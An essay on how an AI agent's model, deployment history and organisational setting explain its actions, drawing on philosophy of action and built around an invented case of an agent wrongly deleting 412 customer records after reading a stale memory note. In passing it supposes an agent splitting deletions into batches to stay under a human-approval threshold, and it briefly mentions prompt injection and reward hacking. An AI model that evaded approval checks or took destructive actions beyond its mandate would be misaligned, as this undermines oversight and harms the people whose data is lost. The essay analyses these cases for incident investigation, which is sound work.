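# What an AI agent's deployment history and institutional setting contribute to explaining its actions

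## What an agent is, and the different questions asked about why it acted

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a command line. Companies use agents to change software, deal with customers and draft legal documents. Sometimes an agent does something nobody asked for, and someone has to explain why. The explanation may lie in the language model itself, which a developer trained before the task began. It may lie in the agent's history since it was deployed, including the instructions it received, the files it read and the notes it kept from earlier jobs. Or it may lie with the organisation that ran the agent and decided what it could access and who would check its work.

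Accident investigators made a similar division long before there were AI agents. In aviation they use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that preceded it, supervision, and the wider organisation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, apply this approach to AI. In their account, system factors (training and design) and contextual factors (the task, tools and information in one deployment) lead to what they call cognitive errors, which lead to the incident. The term refers to observable flaws in how an agent takes in information, understands it, decides and acts, and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

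In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. One can explain the agent's action by saying that a web page contained the hostile text, that the software around the model failed to filter it, or that the agent followed it. These explanations can all be true, so an investigator still has to decide which of them answers the question at hand.

### One step of a run

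A model is a trained network with fixed weights. It maps a text input to a probability distribution over possible outputs, and on its own it cannot open a file or delete a record. The scaffold is the code around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and feeds back the results. An agent consists of a model, a scaffold, tools and instructions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents more briefly in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. A run is the sequence of steps one agent takes on one task, from start to stop, and a transcript is the record of a run.

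*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI employee, describes the loop in Codex CLI, a coding agent from the company. The scaffold first assembles a list that starts with the system prompt, which holds general instructions, and the tool definitions. It then adds a description of the agent's permissions, any standing instructions from the developer or the user, the folder the agent is working in, and finally the user's request. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have. The scaffolds of other agents also add notes from a memory store, a set of files or a database that keeps notes between runs.

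The scaffold sends the whole list to the model. The model writes its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then either a tool call, such as a command to print a file, or a final message to the user. If the model writes a tool call, the scaffold executes it, appends the reasoning, the call and the result to the list, and sends the longer list back. This repeats until the model writes a final message.

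In symbols, let *x*ₜ be the text that the model receives at step *t*, and *w* its weights. The model supplies a distribution *P*(*y* | *x*ₜ; *w*) over outputs *y*. Software draws one output *y*ₜ from it, the tools return a result *r*ₜ, and the next input is the old one with both added at the end:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *y*ₜ + *r*ₜ

The weights stay the same from step to step. Bolin explains that Codex also keeps every request stateless, so the server does not rely on a stored record of the earlier exchange. What happened at step 3 can therefore reach the model at step 40 in two ways. Text from step 3 may still be in the list, either whole or as part of a summary. Scaffolds compact long runs this way to fit the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one step. Step 3 may also have changed something in the world, such as a file, and that change may later appear in a tool's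 output. Since *y*ₜ is drawn at random, two runs with the same input can diverge, and it may only be possible to explain a single step by showing that it was likely.

The pieces of *x*ₜ come from several parties. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a test the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider each contribute some of the context, which can make it hard to reconstruct exactly what an agent saw. Pieces can also go missing. Ezell and colleagues mention a coding agent that leaves a bug in place because some of the terminal's error messages never reached it, so someone who studied only the model would look for the fault in the wrong place.

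### Deployment history, training history and institutional setting

In an invented example, a furniture retailer runs an agent that maintains its customer database. Every Tuesday night its task is to "clear out inactive customer records", and it has one tool for archiving records and another for deleting them. One Tuesday it deletes 412 customer records and archives none, which nobody at the company wanted.

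In the morning the staff work out what led to this. The previous Thursday, the same agent was moving old invoices when the archive ran out of space, so it saved a note in its memory store: "Archive full. Delete old records instead of archiving them." An engineer enlarged the archive on Friday, but nobody removed the note, and on Tuesday the scaffold loaded it into the agent's input. The agent could delete records because the company had given it that permission in spring for a one-off job and never withdrawn it. Company rules require a human to approve any change to 500 or more records, but this change affected only 412.

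Deployment history is what has happened to and around an agent since people put it to use: its instructions, earlier steps and runs, edits to its memory, messages such as Thursday's note, and changes to its tools. Training history is the data and rewards that shaped the model's weights before deployment. If the developer had mostly rewarded the retailer's model for finishing tasks and seldom for stopping to ask, that would be part of its training history. The institutional setting is the organisation within which somebody runs the agent, including the organisation's roles, permissions, purposes and rules, such as the 500-record rule.

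The system prompt is the most important of the things that fall under more than one of these headings. In May 2025, in a case that Ezell and colleagues cite, somebody modified the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, and Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The modification happened at a particular time, so it belongs to the deployment history. The text was also a standing instruction from the company that operated the chatbot, so it was part of the setting too. Ezell and colleagues put system prompts under system factors because a system prompt stays the same across uses. They concede that the line between system and context can blur, and advise analysts to choose whichever category helps them find a fix. That is sensible for repairs, but for explanation it seems better to distinguish the text's provenance (who put it there and when)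 from the fact that the organisation endorses it as a rule for the chatbot.

Permissions also take two forms in Codex. The model receives a written description of what it may do, and if the user changes the permissions mid-conversation, the scaffold adds a message with the new terms. A sandbox, which is a software barrier, also blocks forbidden commands regardless of what the model has read. It covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. So part of the setting can determine what happens without ever being in *x*ₜ.

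A model update during deployment can count as part of both an agent's training history and its deployment history. In April 2025, OpenAI pushed an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users. The likely causes lay in how OpenAI had trained the new version, but for anyone already running an agent on GPT-4o, the update was an event in the agent's deployment.

### The questions inside "why?"

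When the retailer's staff ask why the agent deleted the records, they could be asking any of the following.

- What was the agent trying to do? It was clearing out inactive records and, going by its input, the archive had no room for them.
- What in the model produced the step? Some pattern of activity inside the network made a delete call likely at that point.
- What in its input prompted the step? The note did, together with a task description that left open what "clear out" meant.
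- How did that input come about? Thursday's run wrote the note after a real error, and nobody removed it on Friday.
- Why did the organisation let it happen? The old permission was still in force, and 412 is less than 500.
- How did training make the agent so disposed? The developer rewarded finished tasks more than questions.

These answers are compatible, but they require different evidence. The note is in the transcript, while the reason the permission was still in force may be in someone's email or may not have been written down. Kirgis and colleagues find the same in agent evaluation. An analyst may need only the steps of the run to see whether an agent took some capable action, but also needs the full instructions and constraints to classify something as reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend.

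### Contrastive explanation

Even one of these questions can have several right answers, and the philosopher of science Peter Lipton offers an account of why in *Making a Difference*. A drought and a lack of food reserves may both be causes of a famine in India. A peasant cites the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization cites the government's failure to store food. According to Lipton, they are answering different questions. The drought explains why there is famine in India this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves may explain why there is famine in India rather than in other countries. An explanation that answers "why this rather than that?" is contrastive, and Lipton calls the "that" the foil.

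He proposes that a contrastive explanation has to cite a cause that made the difference between the fact and the foil. Often this is a cause that was present in one case and had no counterpart in the other. If Smith had syphilis and Jones did not, syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of the disease. If both men had syphilis, it no longer explains that contrast, though it is still a cause of Smith's paresis.

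The retailer's case comes out differently with each foil. Why did the agent delete the records rather than archive them? Because of the note, which counted against archiving, while nothing in the input counted in the same way against deletion. The permission to delete does not help here, since the agent had permission to archive as well. (On a rival account by David Lewis, one explains a contrast by citing a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. The permission to delete meets that condition, and so would wrongly count as an explanation. Lipton makes the same objection with two universities that both invite Lewis: the invitation from one does not explain why he went there rather than to the other.)

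We can also ask why this agent acted as it did when another agent did not. Suppose the retailer has a second agent for its trade customers, with the same model, task and memory store, but without permission to delete. Its delete call failed that night, and it sent a message to the staff. The difference between the two agents is explained by the permission and not by the note, which both had read. The answer changes again if we compare the first agent with a different one. If an agent on another developer's model had the same note and permission but had asked a human first, we would look for the explanation in the models and how their developers trained them.

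One can also ask why the agent did this tonight rather than last Tuesday, when it archived everything. The model, the task and the permission were the same then, but the note was not there yet.

A factor that stays constant across a comparison cannot explain the difference, so the choice of comparison limits which causes an investigation can find. If a company only compares an agent's behavior tonight with its behavior last week, and the model hasn't changed, the company won't find the fault in the model. A laboratory that gives two models the same input can trace a difference in their behavior only to the models.

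*Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts* (Weber and Van Bouwel, 2009) ties the choice of foil to the asker's purpose. People who compare what happened with what they expected are surprised, and want to know which causal factor they overlooked. People who compare it with an ideal want to repair or prevent something, so an adequate answer for them must name a difference that somebody can change. In the paper's invented example, heavy rain falls on two cities and cholera breaks out only in the one without sewers. The rain was a cause, but the adequate answer for someone trying to prevent cholera is the lack of sewers, because a city can build them. At the retailer, the engineer who expected the records to be in the archive needs to hear about the note. The manager who wants to prevent a repeat may learn more from the permission and the approval rule, though neither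 had changed since last week.

Fact and foil seldom differ in only one causal respect, a difficulty that Lipton leaves open and that matters in practice. Last Tuesday differed from this one in the note, but also in which customers were inactive and in the random draw. Lipton says the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself, with the effect absent, but that with people we have to settle for a similar case. With agents, an investigator can get closer to the ideal by running the same model many times on the recorded input with the note removed. This requires what Ezell and colleagues list as conditions for reconstructing an incident: the complete inputs, the same model version and runtime environment, and sometimes the scaffold's code.

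### Three positions

According to the model-and-input position, the trained model and its present input are enough to explain what an agent does. In the formula, *w* and *x*ₜ determine the probability of every possible output, so an earlier event can matter only through what it left in *x*ₜ (the present state "screens off" the past). On this view, the note explains the delete call, regardless of who wrote it.

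According to the history position, one also needs the deployment history to understand why the agent acted. The agent could receive exactly the same input on Tuesday in two different cases. In one, Thursday's run wrote the note after a real error. In the other, an employee with a grudge typed the same words. The model assigns the same probability to deletion in both cases, but according to the history position, someone who cannot tell them apart does not fully understand why the agent deleted the records. A defender of the model-and-input position will answer that this person lacks an explanation of the note, which is a different event from the deletion.

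The setting position adds the organisation and its rules to the explanation. The retailer's two agents made much the same call for much the same reasons, and the model and input can't explain why only one call went through. A more contentious argument for the position is that explaining the agent's action requires saying what kind of act it was. The 412 deletions were a mistake at the retailer, but would have been a routine clean-up at a firm whose policy is to erase inactive customers after two years. Opponents can accept this difference and still deny that it has to do with explanation. They can argue that the rules matter for judging the deletion, and that the agent would have made the same call under either policy as long as nothing about the policy reached its input.

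## Explaining an action by the agent's reasons

If asked what the retailer's agent was trying to do on Tuesday night, the staff might say that it wanted to clear out the inactive records and thought the archive was full. This explains the deletion by the agent's reasons, as people usually explain one another's actions. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether such an explanation names a cause of the action, and about what has to be true of someone or something for the explanation to be correct. Their views require different evidence, and the transcript would contain only some of it.

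### Anscombe's question "Why?"

The modern debate goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe. *Intention* (Anscombe 1957) defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where the answer gives a reason for acting. Anscombe sees that this is nearly circular, since we now have to say what a reason for acting is. An answer that mentions an earlier event may or may not give one. Someone who says he knocked a cup off a table because a face at the window made him jump doesn't give a reason for acting, but someone who says he killed a man because the man killed his father does.

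Anscombe considers how people reject the question "Why?" when asked about something they did. They can say "I was not aware I was doing that", or that the movement was involuntary, like a muscle jerking as one falls asleep. Someone who answers "For no particular reason" accepts the question but has no particular reason to give. So an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is one of Smith's, even though sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action.

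Her best-known example is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source to kill the people in the house, who lead a state that is exterminating the Jews, and expects better men to take power once they are dead. The poisoner has explained all of this to the man at the pump. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, his muscles contract, the pump clicks out a rhythm, and his arm throws a face-like shadow on a rockery. She uses the example to ask what the man is doing.

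If we ask the man why he is moving his arm, he can say that he is working the pump. He is working the pump to fill the house's water supply, and he is filling it to poison the people inside. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the answer to each "Why?" is often a further description of the same action. On Anscombe's view, the man does one thing with four descriptions in order, and each after the first gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes. The clicking of the pump is not in this series. In the University of Notre Dame's teaching essay *Anscombe's Intention*, he is asked why he is tapping out that rhythm and replies that he didn't realize he was.

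We can build a series like this for the agent. It called the delete tool to remove 412 records, and it removed them to clear out the inactive customers, which was its task. Other true descriptions fall outside the series, such as "destroying the only copy of these customers' order histories" or "using a permission that somebody should have withdrawn". Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a description belongs. If the agent had deleted 700 inactive customers in two batches of 350, for example, it might have been splitting the job, or it might have been avoiding the human approval that the company requires at 500.

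Anscombe argues that no extra feature present at the time makes an action intentional, so we don't answer this by finding a thought that accompanied the action. Her series describes an order in what someone does, not a process in his mind. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks 2004) quotes her remark that the first thing to consider in an enquiry into a man's intentions is what he actually does, though we might have expected it to be the last. So she would find most of her evidence about the deletion in the transcript: the calls, their order, and whatever the agent wrote about them. She would find some in the surroundings, because moving an arm amounts to poisoning people only if the water has poison in it.

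The agent's statements about itself need more care. Anscombe considers a version in which the man at the pump knows about the poison but claims that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. If that is true, he did not poison anyone intentionally, but she asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying so. She also holds that people normally know what they are doing without observing themselves. She illustrates this with a man's shopping list and the list a detective makes while following him round the shop. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in the shopping, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list.

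A plan that the agent writes before it acts is like the shopper's list. If the plan is to archive 412 records and the tool call deletes them, something went wrong in the execution. If the staff ask for an explanation on Wednesday morning, the agent's answer is more like the detective's list. The scaffold sends the model Tuesday's transcript with a new question at the end, and the model composes an answer from that transcript. The answer may well be good, but the agent is in much the same position as anyone else reading the record.

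People get their own reasons wrong too, and Speaks thinks this undermines Anscombe's criterion. Someone who deceives himself about why he did something still did it intentionally. Conversely, a drunk who falls over may know without observation that he is falling and that dizziness is making him fall, but he does not fall intentionally. Speaks concludes that her criterion doesn't distinguish intentional actions from others. He keeps a weaker claim, that anyone who acts intentionally is doing at least one thing he believes he is doing.

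### Reasons as causes

If people can be mistaken about their reasons, there must be some fact about what those reasons are. Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), that an agent's reason for acting is a cause of the action. At the time, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. If Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude, they did not think that the decision caused the kneeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, this Wittgensteinian view rested on the idea that causal explanations depend on laws, while an explanation by reasons shows how an action fits into a larger pattern of rational behavior. Its proponents concluded that the two had to be different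 kinds of explanation.

A. I. Melden, one of Davidson's opponents, discusses a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Melden holds that we understand the movement once we see it as signaling, without appealing to a cause. Davidson agrees that giving a reason redescribes the action and can place it among rules and conventions (an idea that Alasdair MacIntyre later took much further). But the driver could be approaching a turn, know that he ought to signal, know how to do it, and still raise his arm for another reason, such as to wave to a friend. We can learn from the context that he had a reason to signal, but not that he acted on it.

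Davidson's main argument starts from the fact that a person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, but not for that reason. For example, it may be true that someone exercised and wanted to lose weight, but false that he exercised because he wanted to lose weight. Davidson thinks the difference is causal, and that his opponents have no other account of the "because".

He calls the reason that explains an action its primary reason, and gives two conditions:

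- The primary reason for an action under some description consists of a pro-attitude toward actions with a certain property and a belief that this action, under that description, has the property. "Pro-attitude" covers desires, moral views, habits of taste, passing urges and anything else that counts in favor of acting.
- The primary reason is the cause of the action.

As with Anscombe, a reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room, and alerts a prowler he doesn't know about. These are four descriptions of one action, and wanting to turn on the light is his reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the prowler. At the retailer, the agent's pro-attitude would be toward clearing out inactive customers, and its belief would be that a delete call would do it.

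Davidson spends the rest of the paper answering objections. His opponents argued that beliefs and desires can't be causes because they are states, and only events are causes. He replies that we readily say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect, and that there is usually an event too, such as a driver noticing his turn. Melden objected that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, but wanting to turn on the light seems logically connected to turning it on. Davidson answers that logical connections hold between descriptions of events. For example, "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true, but the fire still had a cause.

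Davidson replies to the objection about laws that some law must cover each case of causation, but it need not use our words for the events. We can be certain that a rock broke a window without being able to predict which blows break which windows. If the *Times* reports a hurricane on page 5 and the *Tribune* reports a catastrophe on page 13, the hurricane may have caused the catastrophe, but nobody would look for a law relating events reported on page 5 to events reported on page 13. The laws behind human action may be neurological or physical and not include the word "reason". A language model's weights give us something like the underlying law, and that calculation doesn't contain the word "reason" either.

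Davidson would need to know which of the agent's reasons caused the deletion. Suppose the system prompt also included an instruction to keep storage costs down. The agent then had two reasons to delete, the cost instruction and the note about the full archive, and both are in the transcript. If the chain of thought mentions only the note, that is evidence that the note was the cause, but a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its output. The staff could instead run Tuesday's input 50 times, then do the same without the cost instruction and again without the note. Suppose the agent deletes in 46 runs with the original input, in 45 without the cost instruction, and in 2 without the note. Then the note was very probably why it deleted. The staff could find the candidate reasons in the transcript, but they would need the model and new runs to choose between them.

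On this account, who wrote the note makes no difference to the agent's reason, as long as the note has the same effect. Davidson's 1963 paper therefore fits the model-and-input position rather well, although he later doubted that states without the right history are beliefs at all.

### The climber and the rope

A reason can also cause an action in the wrong way. Davidson gave the standard example in "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief together cause what they would have justified, but he does not let go intentionally.

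Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) retells a similar case from the earlier literature. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. To exclude such cases, one could require that a reason cause the action "in the right way", but there is no agreed account of what the right way is. In 1963 Davidson hoped for a full set of conditions for intentional action. He later wrote that his essay "Freedom to Act" contradicts that hope, and that we can't analyze the freedom to act without using the notion of intention.

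Something similar could happen to the retailer's agent. Suppose that on Tuesday the agent writes in its chain of thought that the archive has space again and that it will archive the records. It then writes a delete call anyway, because the note contains the words "delete old records" and the model tends to repeat wording it has just read. The note causes the deletion and, taken as an instruction, would also be a reason for it. But the agent has not acted on the note as a reason, so the deletion is closer to a slip of the tongue.

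Removing the note from the input would not reveal a deviant causal chain, in which the note's words cause the deletions independently of their meaning, because the deletions would stop in either case. A better test would be to keep most of the wording but reverse the meaning: "Archive no longer full. Do not delete old records instead of archiving them." An agent that treated the note as a reason should now archive. If it keeps deleting, the words probably caused the deletions regardless of their meaning. Further evidence would have to come from tracing how the note's text affects the output inside the network, rather than from the transcript.

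### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we can ascribe reasons without first finding such a mechanism. We take the intentional stance toward something when we treat it as rational, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act on them. Successful predictions justify the ascription. Stacy, Gabaldon and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance*, stress that the thing may know nothing of the rationale we find in its behavior, for instance when it has learned the behavior without planning it.

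They apply the idea to an automated attendant at a gas station. A customer starts pumping gas, a stranger walks up, and the customer runs away. The system has no example of a carjacking, but it has one of a customer who ran because a car caught fire, and by analogy it can infer that this customer felt threatened. They argue for looking for a rationale partly because bare sequences of events are ambiguous. In their simulation, the event sequence typical of an agent chopping wood fitted the behavior of an agent reacting to the weather as well as the weather sequence did.

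But rationales are ambiguous too, and the usual objection to Dennett is that too many of them fit. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is and believed that keeping still would achieve this. Dennett replies in "True Believers" (1981) that ascribing this belief and desire doesn't help us, because we could already predict that the lectern would stay put. Without the intentional stance, however, we would be nearly helpless to predict the behavior of people, animals and chess computers.

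That rules out ascribing beliefs and desires to a lectern, but it is harder to choose between rival ascriptions to the same agent. Perhaps the retailer's agent wanted to carry out its task and believed that the archive was full. Or perhaps it wanted to follow whatever its memory store told it, or wanted to destroy data and had been waiting for an excuse. Each of these ascriptions predicts Tuesday's deletion, but their predictions differ in other cases. An agent that was waiting for an excuse should also delete other things when it gets the chance, and one that follows its memory store should obey a note that has nothing to do with the task. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argues that a good ascription picks out a real pattern in the behavior, which lets us describe and predict it far more economically than by listing every detail. If two ascriptions do this equally well over everything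 the agent does and would do, he accepts that there may be no further fact about which is right.

I find this more convincing for an agent with thousands of runs than for one with a single run. A single transcript usually fits several accounts of the agent's reasons, and an investigator who stops there can pick the most flattering or the most alarming. Dennett's approach requires a record of how the agent behaves in many different situations. The retailer may have part of that record in the transcripts from earlier Tuesdays, but the rest has to come from tests.

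### A formal definition of intention

Ward and colleagues use this idea of looking across situations to define intention. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that action guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew that he would, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

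The formal version uses a causal model of the situation as the agent believes it to be. The model contains a decision, chance events, and a utility *U*, a number for how good the result is for the agent. Let π be the policy that the agent follows (a rule for choosing its action), π′ an alternative, and *Y* a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if there is some π′ for which

E[*U* | π] ≤ E[*U* | π′, with *Y* fixed as it would be under π]

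and no smaller set of outcomes would do. E stands for the expected value.

The deletion illustrates this, with invented numbers. The agent believes that archiving is impossible, so it can either delete the records or leave them alone. It assigns a value of 10 to clearing the inactive customers and −2 to losing the only copy of their data. Deleting therefore has a value of 10 − 2 = 8, and leaving the records alone has a value of 0.

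| What we guarantee if the agent leaves the records alone | Value of leaving them alone | At least 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The inactive customers are cleared anyway | 10 | Yes |
| The data are lost anyway | −2 | No |
| Both | 8 | Yes |

The agent intended to clear out the customers but not to lose the data. Guaranteeing both outcomes also reaches 8, but clearing is enough on its own, and the condition about smaller sets is there to exclude side effects like this one. An agent that gains 10 from the loss of data and cares about nothing else makes the same delete call, but it intends the loss.

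The definition also excludes desired outcomes that happen by chance. A recommender system that aims to keep people watching does not intend the viewing that happens because someone fell asleep with the app on, since the system's choice made no difference to that viewing.

We can't directly observe an AI system's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioral version of the definition, which tests whether the agent changes what it does when we fix the outcome in the real situation. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent maximizes its expected utility however the situation changes, and adopts one policy over another only when the adopted policy does strictly better.

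In one test of GPT-4, a model from 2023, a user who suspected a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped steering the conversation once the user had said the word, but continued if the user said "apple" instead.

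These are demonstrations on a handful of prompts, and one of them went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or the added sentence may have shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Either way, the sentence meant to guarantee an outcome also changed something else. This is a general difficulty with language models, because the usual way to guarantee an outcome is to tell the model about it, which changes the model's input.

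With that caution, the test can help explain why the agent deleted 700 records in two batches of 350. The staff could rerun the job after telling the agent that no change needs approval that night. If it deletes all 700 at once, avoiding approval was probably part of its intention. If it still uses two batches, it probably had some other reason, such as a limit on the size of a call. The transcript alone might never have settled this, and the test doesn't require examining the network's internals.

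The definition helps less with deviant chains. According to Ward and colleagues, Louis did not intend to kill his uncle with the car, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. That explanation doesn't apply to the climber, who knows who is on the rope. His case is deviant because he didn't decide to loosen his grip, and the causal model takes for granted which events are decisions. The agent that writes "delete" by a kind of slip raises the same problem.

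### Whether language models have beliefs and desires

These explanations apply words such as "wanted" and "believed" to software, and whether they should is still disputed. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a standard view, on which agency requires mental states that cause intentional action, and a rival view, on which agency comes in degrees and depends on how far a system interacts, acts autonomously and adapts. Some skeptical philosophers tie agency to living organisms that maintain themselves, and conclude that current language models are not agents.

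Fourie also recounts an older argument about companies that seems to fit here. Manuel Velasquez held that individual people have intrinsic intentions because each has a conscious mind to hold them, while a company has intentions only "as if". Christian List disagrees. He defines an agent as anything that has states representing how things are and states representing how it would like them to be, and can act on both. He counts firms and courts as real agents because we can't make sense of their behavior otherwise. On List's definition, whether an AI agent qualifies depends on how it works, not on whether it is conscious.

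In "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025), David Chalmers proposes looking for such states directly, by trying to build systems that log what an AI system believes, wants and considers probable over time. He also examines how far current methods fall short of this. If it worked, researchers could read Davidson's kind of evidence from inside the model. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues are warier in "Lessons from a Chimp" (2025). They compare research on whether AI systems scheme with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and too readily credited the animals with human traits.

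The warning applies to our example, since it is easy to write "the agent believed that the archive was full" after reading one transcript. But a belief usually affects more than one kind of behavior. If the agent believed that the archive was full, it should say so when asked how much space is left, hold off on archiving the next batch of invoices, and perhaps mention the problem to the staff. If the note affects only its choice between two tools, "believed" is too strong, and it would be more accurate to say that the note made a delete call likely. The staff can check this by giving the agent the same note with different jobs, without first deciding whether it has a mind.

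## Explaining an action by its setting and its story

Davidson accepted that we can explain an action by placing it among rules and conventions, but he thought this left out the cause. In chapter 15 of *After Virtue* (1981), the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives such context a much larger role. He argues that we can't say what someone is doing, let alone why, until we have placed the action in the history of both the person and the setting.

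The chapter's larger subject is what makes a human life a single whole, which MacIntyre needs to explain for his theory of the virtues. His argument about action is a step toward that explanation, but one can accept it without accepting the rest. *The Virtues of Alasdair MacIntyre*, in First Things, places at the center of his work the question of what makes actions intelligible, which he took up from Wittgenstein.

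### The man in the garden

A man is digging in his garden. If someone asks what he is doing, we could truthfully answer that he is digging, gardening, taking exercise, preparing for winter or pleasing his wife. MacIntyre's argument from there has four premises and a conclusion:

1. One piece of behavior has several correct descriptions.
2. To explain the behavior, we have to know how those descriptions are related: which of them state the man's intentions, which intention is primary, and which short-term intentions serve longer-term ones.
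3. We can't say what someone's intentions are without referring to the settings that make them intelligible.
4. Settings have histories, and the histories of individual people take place within them.
5. So to explain an action is to place it in a narrative.

Anscombe had already made the point about descriptions with her example of the man at the pump, and nobody in this debate denies it. MacIntyre is interested in what it means for explanation. If the man in the garden mainly wants it in order before winter, the exercise and his wife's pleasure are incidental, and we should look to the household's yearly round of work. If he mainly wants to please his wife by getting some exercise, we should look to the marriage, and the state of the garden hardly matters.

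An intention is primary, for MacIntyre, if the man would not have performed the action without it. Suppose he says that he gardens for the exercise and to please his wife. MacIntyre asks whether he would carry on if he found that it no longer pleased her, if he stopped believing that it was healthy, or if he gave up both beliefs. The possible answers point to different explanations:

| He thinks it is healthy but doesn't please her | He thinks it pleases her but isn't healthy | He thinks it does neither | Why he gardens |
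|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on | Stops | Stops | For the exercise |
| Stops | Carries on | Stops | To please his wife |
| Carries on | Carries on | Stops | For both, though either would be enough |
| Stops | Stops | Stops | For both, and only because he has both |
| Carries on | Carries on | Carries on | For some reason he hasn't mentioned |

MacIntyre's definition has trouble with a man who has both reasons and would garden for either one alone. He would still garden if either reason were missing, so neither intention is primary, although together they explain what he does. We can fix this by allowing two intentions to be primary together. The test also brings MacIntyre closer to Davidson than one might expect, because MacIntyre says explicitly that we need to know which of the man's beliefs are causally effective.

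Intentions also have an order in time. Someone at a desk may be writing a sentence, finishing his book, contributing to the debate on the theory of action, and trying to get tenure (a permanent university post). MacIntyre claims that each shorter-term intention is intelligible only by reference to a longer-term one. This is true of anything we do as a means to something else or a stage of it, which covers most of the actions that anyone investigates. But it seems too strong as a claim about all actions, because someone who hums or strokes a passing cat may have no further aim, and Anscombe allowed people to answer "For no particular reason" when asked why they did something.

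MacIntyre uses "setting" broadly to mean an institution, a practice (his term for a shared activity with its own standards of excellence, such as chess or medicine), or some other human environment. The words "gardening", "wife", "book" and "tenure" all refer to settings, and nobody can try to get tenure without universities. Settings also change. Some European farms have a history of several hundred years, during which different families have lived on them. The gardener's marriage has a history too, which presupposes that the institution of marriage has reached a certain point in its history. MacIntyre concludes that narrative history is the basic form in which we describe human action.

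### The stranger at the bus stop

In his other main example, MacIntyre is waiting for a bus when the young man next to him says that the name of the common wild duck is *Histrionicus histrionicus histrionicus*. MacIntyre understands the sentence, but has no idea what the man is doing in saying it. If the man says such things at random intervals, he may be mad. But his remark would become intelligible if any of these stories were true:

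- He has mistaken MacIntyre for someone who asked him for the duck's Latin name in the library yesterday.
- He has just come from his psychotherapist, who told him to overcome his shyness by talking to strangers and to say anything at all.
- He is a Soviet spy, and this is the code sentence by which his contact will know him.

MacIntyre argues that the type of speech act or its purpose, such as "He was answering a question," can't explain the remark without a story. When he continues the scene, the man says that he was answering a question, MacIntyre says that he never asked one, and the man says, "Oh, I know that." The remark is then as baffling as before, because answering a question makes sense only as part of an exchange in which someone asked, or seemed to ask.

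The example leads to MacIntyre's distinction between an intelligible action and a mere event. If someone throws a branch at a car, we can ask him to account for it, whereas if a branch falls on a car, we can only look for causes. According to MacIntyre, in the central cases, identifying something as an action means seeing it as flowing intelligibly from a person's intentions, motives, passions and purposes. He thinks the most basic difference between human beings and everything else is that only human beings can be held to account for what they do.

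MacIntyre holds that the idea of an intelligible action is more fundamental than the idea of an action. He imagines breaking six eggs into a bowl in the middle of a lecture on Kant's ethics, then adding flour and sugar while he continues to lecture. Each step comes from a cookbook, but on his view the result is only a failed candidate for an intelligible action.

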